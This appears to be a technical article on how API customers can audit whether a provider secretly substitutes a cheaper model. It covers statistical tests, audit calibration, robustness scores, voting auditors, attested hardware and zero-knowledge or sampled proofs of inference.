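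The client can also use the count to estimate how often the provider substitutes another model. It subtracts α from the share of answers that look wrong and divides the result by q − α. If that share is 7.8% in the example above, the estimate is (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 10%. The client needs samples from the substitute to know q. The researchers' estimates came within 4 percentage points of the truth for substitutes they had sampled beforehand. If the provider recognises some test requests and answers them with the genuine model, the estimate will be too low for ordinary traffic.

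With 30% substitution, IRIS caught the provider 85% of the time on average and flagged 1.7% of honest providers, but these figures cover only pairs of models that its probes could tell apart well enough. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. The researchers attribute this to real differences in compression and low-level software. A client whose supplier permits such differences would have to count most of those flags as false alarms.

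### A procedure for the client

The client should first write down what the provider promised, including the exact model version, the compression and the settings. It should then choose the smallest share of substitution it wants to detect, the number of tests, and the thresholds. It should do all this before sending the provider anything, because a client who sees the results first can easily find a threshold that the provider fails. The IRIS audit fixes its questions, query count and thresholds before it contacts the suspect. TokenRhythm fixed the thresholds for *API-TAIL* before scoring the answers it had collected from providers.

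Next, the client calibrates its tests on the reference channel. If that channel runs through a marketplace, the client has to make sure the same host answers every time. Fang and colleagues collected their reference answers through OpenRouter with the host fixed and automatic switching to other hosts turned off. The client should then test the reference against itself, using the kinds of prompts it will send later, to measure the false-alarm rate. A test can pass a single calibration by chance, so TokenRhythm repeated its calibration 20 times with fresh samples. It accepted a test only if, in at least 16 of the 20 runs, the test flagged no honest endpoint more than 10% of the time.

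The procedure Zhang and colleagues recommend for auditing shadow APIs shows why calibration matters. They advise clients to avoid any endpoint that fails LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, a benchmark run in at least three sessions, or a check of the seller's legal registration. An endpoint fails the benchmark stage if the standard deviation of its accuracy across sessions exceeds 5 points.

That limit is hard to interpret unless it specifies the number of questions per session. If an honest endpoint has a true accuracy of 80% and answers 100 new questions in each of three sessions, it exceeds the limit by chance about 21% of the time. With 400 questions per session, that falls to about 0.2%. The limit also applies only to variation in the score. An endpoint that scored a steady 37% where the official API scored 84% would stay within the limit, so the client also needs to compare the endpoint's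 average score with the official API's.

During the audit, the client mixes tests with its ordinary requests and sends them from the same account, in the same format and at the same times of day. It sends matching requests to the reference channel in the same period, so that it does not mistake a model update for substitution. It should keep every raw answer, along with the date, the model name returned, the response time and the token counts. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more than twice as much as the official API's in 35% of their comparisons. Switching between models could cause this, but so could retries or heavy traffic, so varying response times justify more testing but not an accusation.

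One audit is weak evidence about the following month. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a small set of fingerprint queries every day or every few thousand requests. However, each audit is another chance of a false alarm. A client who audits an honest provider every month with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of flagging it at least once in a year. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, each audit needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. Alternatively, the client can follow up a flag with a second, larger audit that uses new tests. This removes most flags that came from chance, but an unusual setting will produce the same false alarm again.

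The client therefore has to look for an innocent explanation before it accuses anyone. The easiest step is to read the answers, since empty or cut-off replies suggest a faulty configuration. The client can then check whether the supplier has released an update, and rerun the reference with a higher temperature, a repetition penalty or a typical system prompt. If one of these reproduces the provider's results, substitution becomes much less likely. If the supplier's model also looks wrong when it comes from another host, the fault may be in software both hosts use.

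The client should finish its second audit before asking the provider what it is running. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow APIs, because doing so might have changed how the APIs behaved. A client with a contract will usually have to ask at some point, and it can then send the provider the dates, the settings and a sample of the answers in question. It should keep some tests back to check whether a promised repair has worked.

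## When the supplier's own claim is in doubt

The tests described so far rely on the supplier to answer honestly when the client asks for a reference. Canim and colleagues also consider a supplier that sells access to its own closed model and may cheat by serving a cheaper one under the same name. The client may be an ordinary customer or a provider that resells the service.

The supplier could also cheat by substituting a more expensive model instead of a cheaper one. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* mentions the risk that a lab could secretly do this to inflate its performance figures.

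Without a trusted reference, comparing answers cannot show which model the supplier runs. A watermark proves little, because the supplier can train a cheap model to respond to the same trigger inputs, or mark that model's text with the same key. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also rejects signed receipts, because the supplier under suspicion writes them.

A client can still detect a change by comparing answers. For example, a client that saved a sample of answers in March can test whether June's answers seem to come from the same model. If they don't, the client knows that something has changed, but not whether either version was the one advertised.

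### Testing a published score

A benchmark needs correct answers but no genuine model to compare with, so the client can still use one. It now tests the supplier's claim about quality. If the supplier advertises an accuracy of s and the client measures p on n questions, the test is

z = (s − p) / √(s(1 − s)/n)

The advertised score is a fixed number, so only the client's measurement adds chance variation. The client needs about 550 questions to detect that a service advertised at 84% scores 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Comparing two services took 1,140 questions for each.

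The supplier's claim applies only to a particular benchmark under particular settings. If the benchmark's questions are public, the supplier may have trained the model on them. If the client writes its own questions, it has no published score to test and can only judge whether the service is good enough for its purposes. The client could enforce a minimum accuracy on such questions if the contract specified one.

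Canim and colleagues also list latency and robustness as claims to check, and want the client to look at the consistency of the results as well as their quality. Latency is easy to check because the client can time the answers itself. If a supplier promises that 95% of answers will arrive within two seconds and just meets that promise, the client should expect about 10 slow answers in 200 requests. A client that complains at 16 or more will wrongly accuse such a supplier about 4% of the time. The client should spread the requests over several days, since slow answers tend to cluster when the servers are busy. Speed is poor evidence of which model the supplier is running, because a large model on idle servers can answer as quickly as a small one on busy servers.

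### A score for robustness

Robustness here means resistance to adversarial inputs, which someone has adjusted to make a model give a particular wrong answer. In Canim and colleagues' example, adding a pattern to a picture of a cheetah makes a classifier label it "mouse", although a person still sees a cheetah. They propose measuring robustness by the number of queries an attack needs:

1. The supplier publishes the design of an adversarial generator, a program that adjusts images to push the model towards a chosen label. It also publishes a robustness score for each label.
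2. The client starts the generator with a random image.
3. The generator queries the model and keeps changing the image until the probability of the chosen label passes a threshold.
4. The client repeats this from many random images and compares the average number of queries with the supplier's score.

One proposal is to make the score a sigmoid function of the average number of queries, which squeezes any value into the range 0 to 1. This can hide large differences. With a sigmoid centred on 1,000 queries and a scale of 200, an average of 2,000 queries gives a score of 0.993, and 4,000 gives 1.000 to three decimal places. The raw average would be more informative.

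Such scores are hard to compare between models because the number of queries depends on the generator as well as the model. A supplier could make its model look robust by publishing a weak generator that makes slow progress.

Using the same generator for every model does not fully solve this. Canim and colleagues' generator follows the gradient of the model's output, which a client with black-box access has to estimate from queries. The simplest way is to change one value at a time, which takes over 3,000 queries for a single step on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, though a cleverer method might need far fewer. Even if two services run identical models, the generator may waste queries on one that rounds its probabilities to the nearest percentage point, because small changes to the image may not change the answer.

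Two scores are therefore comparable only if the generator, threshold, query limit and answer format are the same. Even then, a different attack could reverse the ranking. A test that starts from random images measures how easily the model becomes confident about a meaningless picture, not how small a change would make it mistake a cheetah for a mouse, which probably matters more to most clients.

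The score is more useful for checking one supplier over time. The client can rerun the same generator and see whether the number of queries has fallen, although a supplier could easily recognise a stream of random-looking images.

### Auditors who vote

The consensus-based auditor from the same paper is a panel of independent checkers. Canim and colleagues designed it for models whose architecture and training procedure are public but which the client lacks the resources to run. Each checker runs the model, measures the performance of both the model and the supplier's service, and posts the results to a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can rewrite. The majority's figures become the official result. Checkers who voted with the majority earn tokens, and clients pay tokens to see the results. A trusted gatekeeper controls access to the record.

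Voting corrects independent mistakes. If each of five checkers is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. But if three of them collude, they decide the result. Canim and colleagues assume that the checkers are trustworthy, or distrust each other too much to collude.

The checkers could also agree on a false result without conspiring. The system rewards agreement, and the supplier's advertised score is an obvious figure to agree on. A checker who copies it saves the cost of running the model and may still be paid. The organisers could discourage this by sometimes submitting a weakened model with a false advertised score.

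If the model is closed, the checkers cannot run it themselves, but they can query the service from separate accounts and compare their scores. This could reveal whether the supplier treats some customers better than others.

In a related approach, several parties run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this needs only one honest party instead of an honest majority. But the honest party needs the weights, so Song argues that the approach does not suit a single company with a closed model.

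### Independent evaluators

For a closed model, an independent evaluator with a private test set is the closest substitute for a reference channel. The client trusts the evaluator to write fair questions, mark the answers correctly and report the result honestly. Since the supplier sees the questions during the test, the evaluator needs either new questions each time or an enforceable promise that the supplier will not keep the old ones.

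The score applies only to the version that the evaluator tested, even if a later version has the same name. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) points out that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the public receives the tested model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) notes that developers may also routinely update a deployed model in response to user feedback.

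Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing through ordinary customer accounts and publishing a sample of the answers with each score. If the answers a client gets later differ from the sample, the score may be out of date. A small change could still go unnoticed even when the answers match.

If the supplier cooperates, a trusted auditor can also estimate a model's accuracy on a customer's own data without knowing the right answers. Jiang Zhu, Qingqing Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a method in *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information*. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At successive stages of training, they record the model's accuracy and the mutual information between its inputs and the outputs of its inner layers, then fit a regression that predicts accuracy from mutual information.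 The auditor calibrates the method on data similar to the training data, so the estimate may be wrong if the customer's data are different.

### Attested hardware

A supplier can also use a trusted execution environment to offer evidence about the machine while keeping the model secret. This is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or change. When the software starts, the hardware calculates a hash of it and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the client can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.

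Cai and colleagues describe how to run a language model this way. They combine a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with an Nvidia graphics processor that supports the same kind of protection. The program inside creates its own encryption key, so clients can confirm that they are connected to it and that the operator cannot interfere with the traffic. The inference program has to be open source so outsiders can inspect it, but the weights can stay private. The program hashes the weights and checks that a given model name always corresponds to the same hash.

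They measured the cost for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor:

| | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −3% |

A commercial service usually handles many requests at once, so the 3% loss is the most relevant figure for its costs. A larger model spread over several processors could have different overheads.

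The client now has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Song says this includes trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Song also notes that this protection does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. The client also relies on whoever inspected the inference program, because the hardware will attest to a program even if it is faulty. With a closed model, an unchanged hash shows that the supplier is still using the same weights, but not that they match what it advertised.

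### Commitments to the weights

A supplier commits itself to one set of weights by publishing their hash. But a dishonest supplier could publish the hash of its best model and run another, so someone has to compare the hash with the weights that are running.

Chan and colleagues propose a public trust that would license training data and check that developers had used nothing else. The trust would send the hash of each approved model to the company that rents out the computers, which would refuse to deploy any other weights. The client would then have to rely on both the trust and the computing company. The plan does not work if the developer runs the model on its own hardware. In that case, if the trust holds a copy of the weights, it can compare the deployed model's log-probabilities with those of its copy. If only the developer has the weights, Chan and colleagues see little that the trust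 can do.

A hash is most useful for linking an evaluation to a service. If the evaluator tests weights with a certain hash, and attested hardware later reports the same hash, the client knows that the score applies to the weights now in use. An update changes the hash, so the client knows that the model needs a new evaluation. The hash does not cover the temperature, hidden instructions or reasoning effort, so the supplier has to commit to those as well. Song's design includes the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule in the commitment.

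### How a proof of inference works

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the hardware. Samardžić (2023) explains in *Blockchain-Based Verifiable and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference* that anyone checking a computation normally has to know the function, which conflicts with keeping the model secret. A zero-knowledge proof resolves this conflict by showing, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the answer.

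The supplier writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers, commits to the intermediate values, and then proves that all the equations hold. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck can check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, which a supplier with a false sum is extremely unlikely to pass. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the supplier proves that each input and output appears in a table of valid pairs. A hash function can generate the challenges in place of the verifier, so the supplier can produce the proof alone and send it with the answer.

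A client who accepts the proof still relies on the underlying cryptography, the program that checks the proof, and the supplier's word about which model the commitment represents. Jiang Zhu and colleagues point out that such proofs show that an answer came from an agreed model but do not measure the model's quality. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses this with proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, according to Xia and colleagues. It reports proving times of up to 131 seconds for a 512-token test.

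### What proofs cost

Until recently, proofs were too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving 2,000 generated tokens with a system called zkLLM would take about 18 days. The estimate takes 803 seconds, the time to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and multiplies it by 2,000. But one pass can cover many tokens, and Xia and colleagues say the 803 seconds covered 2,048. They also say that newer systems prove a whole generated answer at once.

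The table converts developers' reported figures into proving time per token. The hardware, models and security levels differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 51 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 seconds |
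| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 0.009 seconds |

The AI company Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary serving software, according to Help Net Security. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes around 20 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

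Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove an integer version of the model, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. To prove its answers exactly, even an honest supplier would have to serve the integer version to its customers, and clients would need benchmark scores for that version.

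FlashProve has other limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, does not hide the model's architecture, and works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. By default, each proof covers only one token. Solberg says an optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. UA.News reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

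### Checking only a sample

Proofs take less computation if they cover only part of the work. Song's system leaves the floating-point service unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of each computation. A supplier that gets half the pieces wrong passes one check half the time and all 105 checks with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song uses this many because a cheating supplier could keep trying in private until the selection missed its errors.

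At the default settings, a supplier could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 6.6. Even with only 153 checks, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the overhead much further by giving up full cryptographic security. The supplier commits to a record of the computation and reveals selected values. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The client has to accept an assumption about how neural networks behave, called separability.

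Alternatively, the client could ask for full proofs of a few answers, chosen at random after it has received them. The supplier could not know in advance which answers it would have to prove. If it used another model for one answer in ten and could not produce valid proofs for those answers, 29 requests for proof would be enough for a 95% chance of catching it, as with the perfect tests described earlier. If the supplier had to prove only one answer in a hundred, FlashProve's overhead would fall from 72 to 94 times the work of serving the answers to less than the work of serving them. The supplier would still have to serve a version of the model whose answers it could prove, and keep what it needed to prove any answer the client might choose.
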